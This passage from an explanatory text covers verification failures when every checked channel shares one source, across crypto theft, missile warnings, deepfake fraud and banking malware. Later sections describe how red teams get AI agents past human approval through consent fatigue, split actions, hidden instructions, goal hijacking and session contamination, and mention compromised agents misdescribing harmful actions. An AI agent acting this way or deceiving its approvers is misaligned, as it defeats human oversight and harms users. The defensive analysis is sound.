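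Each signer checked a proposed transaction in Safe{Wallet}, a web interface made by an outside supplier, and then signed it with a small hardware device that held the signer's key. On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. They had instead signed a change to the program that controlled the sending wallet, which gave the attackers control of that wallet. Bybit (2025) reported losing more than 400,000 units of ether and a related token, worth over $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

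The shared component was the web interface. According to NCC Group, the attackers took over a computer belonging to one of the supplier's developers and used it to insert their own code into the interface. The interface worked normally except when Bybit was about to carry out a transaction. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that all the signers had seen the correct destination and that the web address was genuine.

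On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. DL News reports that later investigations by the security firms Sygnia and Verichains traced the theft to the supplier instead. The difference matters for any system with several approvers, because the attackers would have had to break into each signer's device separately, but they deceived all the signers by altering one web page.

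An independent path gives people little protection if they cannot read what it shows. In this case, the hardware devices provided such a path. They received the real transaction because they had to sign it, and their screens did not depend on the web interface. But the signers approved it without checking the full details on the devices, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM. Zhou blamed the way the devices presented those details, saying in a live broadcast quoted by American Banker that the display "doesn't exactly show the destination; it shows a lot of code".

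The signers could also have decoded the transaction on a separate computer. If each of three signers had an independent 20% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Ten signers would raise it to 89%. But if every signer relies on the interface, ten are no more likely than one to detect the forgery. People who expect others to check the transaction may also be less likely to check it themselves.

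### A false missile attack on the warning displays

On 9 November 1979, displays at several American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. One was at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for such attacks. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981), by the US General Accounting Office, found that someone had accidentally fed test scenario data into the live warning computers.

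This accident had the same effect as a coordinated attack. The scenario was meant to imitate a real missile attack, so the false missiles formed a plausible pattern. The command posts agreed with one another because they all received their data from NORAD's computers.

Duty officers checked the warning independently by speaking directly to the stations that operated the warning satellites and radars, none of which had detected any missiles. This took only minutes, and it worked because it bypassed the computers that held the scenario. The officers did not need to find anything wrong with the picture on their displays.

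A second false alarm, in June 1980, was easier to recognise from the displays alone. A faulty computer chip inserted random numbers of missiles into the messages NORAD sent out. The numbers kept changing with no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different totals.

The US military seeks confirmation of an attack from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects, a practice it calls dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines shortly after launch, and ground radars detect the missiles later in flight. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm in an infrared satellite but does not create a radar echo. In September 1983, such reflections led a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, and the ground radars never detected anything.

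The rule is very effective against unrelated faults. Suppose each kind of sensor gives one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. If the alarms are independent, they will overlap about once in 26,000 years. But a test scenario in the computers that process both kinds of data can produce both alarms at once whenever someone loads it. The two kinds of sensor therefore need to rely on different physics and also send their data to the decision-makers by separate routes.

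Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite's report of a launch also takes some minutes, and an intercontinental missile flies for only about 30. Missiles launched from nearby submarines leave even less time. The military accepts this delay because acting on a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

### Calling a number already on file

For payments, the closest equivalent to contacting the sensor stations is calling the person who supposedly made the request. The employee has to take the phone number from a record that predates the request, because a number supplied in the email or by a caller would connect the employee to the attacker.

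Fraudsters have adapted to employees who seek a second opinion by having an accomplice provide it. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three men over an alleged fraud of about $129 million. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* summarises the indictment, which alleges that someone imitating a company's chief executive would ask an accounting employee to help with a confidential deal, then refer the employee to a supposed lawyer at an international firm. The supposed lawyer was another member of the group, usually posing as a real lawyer at that firm. The three men are presumed innocent.

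Looking up the lawyer's name would have confirmed only that a real lawyer by that name worked at a real firm. To verify the lawyer's involvement, the employee would have had to call the firm on its published number and ask whether this lawyer was handling the deal. The fraudsters also tried to stop employees from consulting anyone else. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* quotes, from the indictment, a handwritten script that one defendant allegedly kept for the lawyer's calls. If an employee asked whether colleagues had signed confidentiality agreements, the caller was to reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet.

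The same method worked against an Italian bank's chairman. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the instruction, and the finance department transferred €95 million abroad on the chairman's orders. The call added little evidence that the instruction was real, because the same attacker may have been behind both the message and the call.

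A company that verifies requests by calling back must also protect the phone numbers it relies on. An attacker who can change a supplier's number in the company's records can later answer the call and confirm a false invoice. The company should therefore treat changes to contact details as carefully as payments, for example by calling the old number and waiting before using the new one. Secret requests should never be exempt from the call, since an honest chief executive loses nothing by confirming a secret deal personally.

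### Tying an approval to a payee and an amount

A call can establish that a payment is genuine, but malware may still change the account number before the bank receives it. European law addresses this with a rule called dynamic linking, in Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019. It covers payments that people make remotely by electronic means, such as online bank transfers. The rule has four parts:

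- The payer must see the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to that amount and payee.
- The bank must check that the code corresponds to the amount and payee that the payer approved.
- Any change to the amount or the payee must make the code invalid.

One way to do this uses a secret key that only the bank and the payer's device hold. The device calculates

code = F(key, payee, amount, transaction number)

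where F is a cryptographic function whose result nobody can predict without the key. Suppose a customer approves €500 to account A, and malware changes the order to €5,000 to account B. The bank puts account B and €5,000 into the same calculation, gets a different code and rejects the payment. The transaction number stops the attacker from reusing a code for an identical payment later.

The calculation protects only the data that reaches the device. If malware controls the screen, it can show the customer a payment to account A while requesting a code that authorises a payment to account B. The regulation therefore also requires banks to protect the amount and payee at every stage, including when the customer sees them. A strong design displays them on a device the attacker cannot reach, where the customer can read them before approving.

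In the Bybit theft, each signature was valid only for the exact transaction that the device had signed, so nobody could alter the transaction afterwards. But the signers had no readable display of what it would do. They expected a transfer, so a display showing "replace the program that controls this wallet" would have given them a good reason to stop.

Dynamic linking would not have prevented the Arup payments. The employee meant to send those amounts to those accounts, so a correct display would only have matched the fraudsters' instructions. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it does not. This check uses information from the receiving bank, which is much harder for a fraudster to falsify than an invoice. But it shows only who owns the account, so a fraudster can pass it by opening an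 account in the name on the false invoice.

### When the second path is compromised too

Attackers can compromise the second path as well. *A Case Study of Eurograbber* (2012), by the security companies Check Point and Versafe, describes a campaign that did this and stole more than €36 million from over 30,000 bank customers in Italy, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands.

The banks sent a one-time code by text message for each online transfer. An attacker who controlled a customer's computer would not have the code, because it went to the phone. Eurograbber overcame this in several steps:

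1. Malware infected the customer's computer and waited for the customer to log in to the bank.
2. It added a false security notice to the bank's page, asking for the customer's phone number and type of phone.
3. The attackers sent a text message to that number with a link to supposed security software, which was malware for the phone.
4. At a later login, the malware on the computer started a transfer to the attackers' account.
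5. The bank sent a code by text message. The malware on the phone hid the message from the customer and passed the code on, and the malware on the computer used it to complete the transfer.

Including the payee and amount in the text message would not have helped, because the customer never saw the message. The computer and the phone were separate devices, but the attackers used the computer to reach the phone by altering a page so that it told customers to install the phone malware.

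This dependence greatly reduces the value of a second path. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising a customer's computer and a 5% chance of compromising the phone separately. If the two events are independent, the chance of compromising both is 0.5%. But if half of the customers with infected computers follow the false instructions, the chance is 5%, ten times as high.

Second paths are still useful despite this objection, since Eurograbber needed extra malware and the customer's cooperation to defeat this one. But the bank has to set up the second path without relying on the first, for example by posting a device to the customer's home or registering it at a branch. A simple device with its own screen and no way to install software would have stopped Eurograbber's method. A bank can also tell customers that it will never ask them to install security software through its website,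 though this only works if they remember the warning.

An organisation can also choose verification paths that take different skills and kinds of access to compromise. An attacker who can clone a voice may be unable to alter the company's supplier records, and one who has broken into its network may be unable to answer a phone at head office. Internet telephones and electronic records reduce this difference, because one network administrator may control both.

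### Separate routes and time to stop a mistake

When two people must approve an action, each should have a different source of information. For a payment to a new supplier, one could call the supplier on a number from the signed contract while the other compares the account details with the bank's records. If the second person sees only the form the first completed, the second signature mostly confirms that the form is complete. They should also decide separately, because seeing a colleague's approval can make a doubtful request look safe.

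In one case in the New York indictment, an investment bank employee authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million in October 2024 after contact with a fake chief executive and a fake lawyer, but the bank's back office stopped the money before it left. Biometric Update presents this as evidence of the value of independent financial controls, but Brinsa points out that the indictment gives no reason for the back office's intervention. The case therefore shows that it helps if people whom the fraudsters have not contacted can stop a payment, though not which check the back office used.

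Delaying a payment gives people who do not depend on the original request time to check it. Arup's employee made the 15 transfers within a week, so a rule that held the first large payment to each new account until head office confirmed it could have prevented the whole loss. The delay helps only if one of these people learns about the payment and looks into it, so the notice should go automatically to someone the requester did not choose.

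Being able to reverse an action limits the loss when every check has failed. Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, which led to the recovery of about €53 million of the €95 million. Reuters' sources said the money still missing had passed through several accounts and into cryptocurrencies. Bybit could not recall its transfer through a bank, because a confirmed blockchain transaction is final. However, a wallet can be built to delay any change to its controlling program, so that independent software could decode the change and alert the owners before it takes effect.

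### Approving what an AI agent wants to do

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they delete files, send money or share data. If the agent writes the request, the approver may have no information beyond the agent's description. An agent misled by a false web page or tool result can describe an action incorrectly by mistake, and a compromised agent can describe a harmful action as harmless.

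*Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) covers twelve months of tests by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team reports that getting around human approval was the failure it exploited most consistently. Some testers sent so many requests that people approved them out of habit (consent fatigue). Others exploited systems that did not always ask for approval when they should have. The testers also split harmful actions into small steps, none of which clearly needed a review.

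In several tests, malicious external input led to serious results such as data theft without any human action after the agent had started, so the attacks did not have to deceive an approver. Microsoft says successful bypasses were very frequent but gives no counts of systems or attempts. The findings therefore show that some agents already in use have these weaknesses, but not how common the weaknesses are.

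Microsoft advises developers to build approval prompts from the underlying tool calls, the exact commands the agent wants to send, rather than from the agent's description. For example, an agent might describe an action as "pay the March invoice from our cleaning company" when the tool call would send €48,000 to an account the user has never paid. A separate program can read the amount and the account from the call and show them to the user. As with dynamic linking, the system should carry out only the call the user approved and ask again if anything in it changes.

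This ensures that the prompt accurately records the action, but not the reason for it. If the agent took the account number from a forged invoice, the prompt will correctly display the forger's account. The user still needs the cleaning company's details from an earlier contract or a phone call to check it against. The program that builds the prompt also has to run where the agent cannot alter it.

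The advice is harder to apply to computer-use agents, because their commands may be only clicks at points on a screen. An approver learns almost nothing from "Click 640 pixels across and 410 down", and a picture of the button may be false, as in the attack that swapped two buttons in the screenshot. The service that receives the click is better placed to describe its effect. For instance, a bank can send the payee and amount to the customer's own device before it carries out an agent's order.

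Microsoft also recommends splitting combined actions into their parts before asking for approval, using fixed rules to decide when to ask, and requiring stronger approval for actions that are harder to undo or could do more damage. Developers should watch how often the agent asks, since a sudden increase may be an attempt to tire the user.

### Which actions are worth the cost

Independent checks cost staff time and delay honest work. Whether one is worthwhile depends on the chance p that a request is fraudulent, the unrecoverable loss L if it succeeds, the share s of frauds that the check would stop, and the cost C of the check. The check saves money on average if

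p × s × L > C

Suppose a call-back costs €20 and stops 90% of frauds. If one request in 100,000 is fraudulent, the call is worthwhile only for losses above about €2.2 million. If one in 1,000 is fraudulent, the threshold falls to about €22,000. These rates are illustrative, but because the threshold depends on the fraud rate, a company should not apply the same rule to every payment. A regular payment to a known account carries much less risk than a first payment to a new account, a change of bank details or an urgent request for secrecy.

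Fatigue is another reason to be selective. Someone who approves 200 requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is malicious, will see a malicious one about every 50 working days, and by then approval has become a habit. Asking about only the two riskiest requests each day leaves time to check them properly, provided the rule for choosing them catches the malicious one. European payment law similarly lets banks skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, but limits how many such payments a customer can make, or their total value, before the bank has to require it again.

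An attacker who knows the threshold for human verification will try to stay below it. A limit on each payment would miss a large theft divided into many small ones, so the rule should also count the total sent to new accounts over several days. Rules for AI agents should likewise cover combinations of actions that are harmless separately but harmful together, such as collecting private files, compressing them and sending them to an outside address.

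The formula works poorly for rare disasters, because nobody knows p well and L may be larger than an organisation can survive. An independent path is justified, even if fraud or error seems very unlikely, for transfers that could bankrupt a company, deletion of the only copy of important records, changes to who controls an account, and weapons launches. For most of these actions, waiting an hour does little harm compared with a mistake. A missile warning leaves less time, so the military has to build and staff the independent paths in advance.

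One trustworthy alarm should be enough to trigger an emergency stop, because shutting down a machine by mistake usually does less harm than shutting it down too late. Restarting it can wait until someone has inspected the machine itself.

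## How these failures are classified

Researchers in different fields classify these failures by different criteria. Safety engineers classify them by cause, control theorists by what the attacker was able to do, and people who study vehicles and AI agents usually by which part of the system the attacker reached. One attack can therefore have several correct labels that suggest different repairs.

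### Causes and resources

Safety engineers call failures dependent when they occur together more or less often than independent failures would. In a common-cause failure, such as the ice on flight 888T, one cause affects several channels directly. In a cascading failure, one part's failure causes another to fail. The Arup fraud resembled a common-cause failure, because every supposed colleague reached the employee through the same invitation. Eurograbber resembled a cascade, because the attackers used the infected computer to get malware onto the phone.

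Repairing the first kind of failure requires a path that avoids the shared cause, and the second requires a barrier between the channels.

Engineers can look for links between channels in advance with a dependent-failure analysis, which lists anything several channels share, such as a power supply or a batch of parts. The list also helps defend against attackers if it includes items such as the author of a web page or an administrator's account.

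André Teixeira and colleagues describe an attacker by three resources: knowledge of the system's model, the ability to read its data, and the ability to alter it. Stuxnet's replay required reading and altering data but no knowledge of the model. The false-data attack on a power grid required knowing the model and altering meter data, but not reading it. Smith's covert attack required a good model and control over both the commands and the measurements.

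This description shows which protections would not help against a given attack. A replay doesn't require knowledge of the plant's equations, so keeping them secret doesn't prevent it. Hiding meter readings likewise doesn't stop an attacker who can work without them.

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models, also classify attacks by the stage at which they happen. In its report AI 100-2, NIST, the US standards institute, sorts attacks by stage, goal and the attacker's knowledge, among other things. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue, is organised by the attacker's steps, from reconnaissance to damage. It developed from a list of threats that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations compiled in 2020, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

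Whether an attack happens during training or while the system is in use matters for repairs, because better sensors will not remove a weakness that an attacker put into the model during training. But nearly all the attacks on cars and web agents discussed here happen during use, so classifying them by stage does not separate them. It also leaves out how many channels were false.

### The part under attack

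Khan and colleagues sort their 48 vehicle studies first by sensor, with a separate class for attacks on fused perception. They also record the stage, the goal, the attacker's knowledge, and whether the attacker changed a physical object or interfered with the sensor. Under this scheme, a phantom made with a projector and a laser is an "appearing attack" on fused perception, carried out through the sensors.

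The fused-perception class does not separate attacks that left a channel uncompromised from those that did not. Four of its seven studies attacked several sensors at once. The other three each attacked only one sensor (a camera, a LiDAR or a GPS receiver) and relied on the fusion software to spread the error.

Khan and colleagues also divide the attacks into 20 methods. They describe one method in passing as coordinated manipulation of several sensors, but apply the same label to objects that deceive only a LiDAR or only a radar. Counting the studies with that label would therefore overestimate the number of coordinated attacks.

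Zhang and colleagues list 34 types of attack, most named after a sensor and an effect. One type is a physical object that both the camera and the LiDAR fail to detect. The list has no matching type for a phantom object that both sensors detect, so the phantom has to be classified under two types, an infrared attack on the camera and a laser attack on the LiDAR.

Each type has a graph in which the points are errors and the arrows give the conditions under which one error leads to another. When a laser spoofs just the LiDAR, the false object survives fusion only if the LiDAR dominates the combined result. When both sensors miss an object, both errors enter the fusion step, so neither has to outweigh a correct reading. The same notation could describe a false object in both sensors. However, Zhang and colleagues do not treat stealth systematically, so the graphs do not generally show whether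 a consistency check would detect the attack.

For robots controlled by large AI models, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, classify each attack by the first trust boundary that the attacker breaches. They define twelve such boundaries. Three are especially relevant to false readings:

- **Perception and sensors:** the attacker corrupts a raw signal, for example with a laser or a patch that disturbs the camera image.
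- **The physical scene:** the attacker places a real sign, screen or label in view, and the camera reads it correctly.
- **World state:** the attacker forges the robot's record of where things are, although the sensors may be working properly.

The projector-and-laser phantom is classified under perception and sensors, and so is a sticker that deceives one camera while every other sensor reads correctly. Liu and colleagues allow an attack to have several labels, but this does not distinguish the two attacks when all the deceived sensors lie behind the same boundary.

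The schemes for AI agents cover different failures. In June 2026, Microsoft added seven categories to its taxonomy, including one for visual attacks on computer-use agents. This category covers content that looks harmless to people but carries instructions for the agent, such as text too small for a person to read. The fake cookie notice fits it poorly because a person could see the notice inside the banner, and it worked by resembling an ordinary notice rather than by giving the agent a command.

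Another new category, goal hijacking, covers instructions that seem to fit the user's task but redirect the agent's goal. It also fits imperfectly, because the agent with the fixed plan kept its goal and clicked where the plan specified.

A third category is session context contamination, in which an attacker introduces information early in a session that distorts later decisions. No single step looks abnormal, as with the slow drift that misleads navigation systems. Microsoft's testers found that detecting this requires analysing the whole session, which most of the systems they attacked could not do.

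*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts hostile online content by the part of the agent's work it affects. The six targets are perception, reasoning, memory, action, networks of agents and the human supervisor, according to The Decoder's article *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI*.

Perception traps exploit the gap between what a person sees and what a machine reads, for example by hiding instructions in a page's code. A page that shows the same false notice to people and machines has no such gap, so it fits better under semantic manipulation, the class for content that distorts an agent's reasoning.

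In one example from the class for networks of agents, a false financial report makes many trading agents sell at the same moment, so their agreement has a common cause. In another, the attacker splits a harmful message across several sources, and the attack begins only when agents combine the pieces. A check for contradictions could miss this attack because the pieces do not have to describe the same fact.

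OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of ten major risks for agentic applications. The list includes agent goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. Like Microsoft's taxonomy, it covers failures in or around an AI agent.

### Three cases compared

The table applies these schemes to the phantom on the road, the fake cookie notice and the Arup call. "Outside" means the scheme was not designed for that kind of system.

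| Scheme | Phantom in camera and LiDAR | Page false in screenshot and code | Faked video call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Joint failure without a shared part; the attacker is the common cause | Common cause: one author supplies both views | Common cause: one invitation supplies every "colleague" |
| Control theory | Attacker alters both sensors and roughly knows their calibration | Attacker alters the page and can predict the agent's steps | Attacker controls the whole call and has recordings of the people imitated |
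| Adversarial machine learning | Attack on a model in use, with partial knowledge | Attack on a model in use, with knowledge of the task and likely plan | Outside: a person judges the evidence |
| Khan and colleagues | Appearing attack on fused perception | Outside | Outside |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two types, one for each sensor | Outside | Outside |
| Liu and colleagues | Perception and sensors | Outside | Outside |
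| Microsoft | Outside | Visual attack or goal hijacking, neither exact | Outside, unless an agent misled the person |
| Franklin and colleagues | Outside | Semantic manipulation | Outside, unless an agent misled the person |
| OWASP | Outside | Closest to agent goal hijack | Outside, unless an agent misled the person |

The labels differ most for the video call. The schemes built around AI models do not cover it because no AI system was deceived, even though the fraudsters used AI to make the fakes. A safety engineer can describe it in the same terms as the web page, since one source supplied all the evidence in both cases.

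Control theory comes closest to defining a general class of failures in which all channels agree. Pasqualetti and colleagues call an attack undetectable if the system could produce the same output in normal operation, regardless of the number of channels. But their theory requires equations that describe the system, which nobody has for a video call.

Common-cause failure is a broader class because it includes channels that fail together but give different wrong readings, which a consistency check may detect. The vehicle schemes have classes for particular combinations of sensors. None of the twelve boundaries, Microsoft's seven new categories or the six agent traps is defined by false content that agrees across every checked channel.

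### How many false answers a goal requires

Foerster and colleagues classify attacks on their isolated planner by the attacker's goal. An attack's difficulty depends on how many of the second model's answers about the screen must be false and on what the plan already contains.

| Attacker's goal | What has to be false | What the plan must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent to the attacker's site | One answer | A routine step, such as looking for a cookie notice |
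| Make the task fail | One answer | A branch that leads to a dead end |
| Make the agent click on a chosen element | An answer steered by an altered image, if the attacker cannot imitate the element | A step that looks for something to click |
| Transfer money or submit a form | At least two answers that fit together | The transfer or submission itself |
| Steal data | The answers behind both the reading and sending steps | A step that reads data, followed by one that sends it |
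| Add a new kind of action | Impossible by this route | Nothing, because the planner fixes the steps |

For a transfer, one false answer might identify the wrong recipient field and another the wrong confirmation button. The agent must also be logged in to the payment service at that moment, and the attacker cannot directly observe whether it is. Making a task fail is easier. It brings the attacker no direct gain, but a company might do it to agents visiting a competitor.

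The ranking counts false answers during a task, not false channels. The HTML5 cookie notice required only one false answer, but both the screenshot and the page code supported it. A payment might require two false answers, each supported by two channels.

Requiring two answers protects most when the attacker has to influence two separately controlled pages. Suppose each deception works half the time. If the two succeed or fail independently, both work in a quarter of attempts. But if one page supplies the evidence for both answers, and the agent either trusts that page or doesn't, both work in about half of attempts, so the second answer adds little protection.

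Because the plan is fixed, a person can inspect its steps before the agent starts. This inspection could reveal an unexpected payment step, but not a false answer about the recipient, because the second model has not yet processed the screen.

### Distinctions that change the remedy

**Fault or attack.** Liu and colleagues point out that the same collision can result whether a robot misses an obstacle through an ordinary error or because someone designed a patch to hide it. After an ordinary error, engineers can measure how often it happens and repair or replace the weak part. After an attack, they also have to find out how the attacker got in and expect the next attempt to be different. An independent way to check the data helps in both cases. In 1979, NORAD's officers disproved a false warning by calling the sensor stations, without first having to know whether the false data came from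 an accident or an enemy.

These failures can be classified by whether the adversary has falsified some of the checked channels or all of them. If enough channels are uncompromised, engineers can improve the comparison, for example by using a median or having the most precise sensors report first. If every checked channel is false, they need information from outside the comparison.

An incident report should record who could control each channel and what that channel would have shown in both the true and the false state. Few of the labels in the table contain this information. Counting the honest channels isn't enough, because in the frustum attack the honest camera's image fitted both states.

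Listing the channels involved in a failure can reveal repairs that classifying it does not, as the Bybit theft shows. The theft was a supply-chain attack, because the attackers entered through a supplier's developer, and that label suggests better security at the supplier. It was also a common-cause failure, which draws attention to the web page that all the signers used. A list of channels would have included the signers' hardware devices and pointed to a third repair, a readable display, which would still help if attackers found another way to alter the page.

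Liu and colleagues recommend different defences for corrupted signals and for real but misleading objects. Corrupted signals require more robust perception, while a misleading sign requires a rule about who may give the robot orders, because the camera has already read the sign correctly.

Limiting the authority of signs would not help with every staged scene. A cardboard car on a road contains no instructions, so the vehicle needs another way to examine it, such as a view from the side.

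It also helps to separate interference at the sensor from later changes to the reading, because signatures protect only against the later changes.

These failures can be classified by whether the attacker supplies a false fact or an unwanted instruction. Many of the agent categories concern hidden or hostile instructions, which a filter can search for, but a coordinated attack may contain none. Liu and colleagues, for example, describe a robot that follows its user's request but makes a harmful plan because someone has falsified an object's reported position.

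Checking the plan does not catch a forged record if the checker relies on the same record. The checker may correctly conclude that the plan would be safe if the record were true. A second AI model can fail in the same way if it shares the planner's source of information or its weaknesses. Forged records have received little study. Of the 58 attack records Liu and colleagues collected, 29 involve perception and sensors and only four involve the world state. These figures measure researchers' attention, not how often such attacks happen.

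These failures can be classified by whether the judge is a machine or a human. Developers can retrain a model or change its software, but an organisation protects a human approver mainly through procedures, readable displays and time to check. The agent schemes include a class for the human supervisor. The Decoder's examples of this class are misleading summaries, approval fatigue and people's tendency to trust machines.

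None of these categories covers an alert approver who compares an accurate summary with a forged invoice. That approver needs an independent way to check the invoice, which remedies for fatigue or misleading summaries do not provide.
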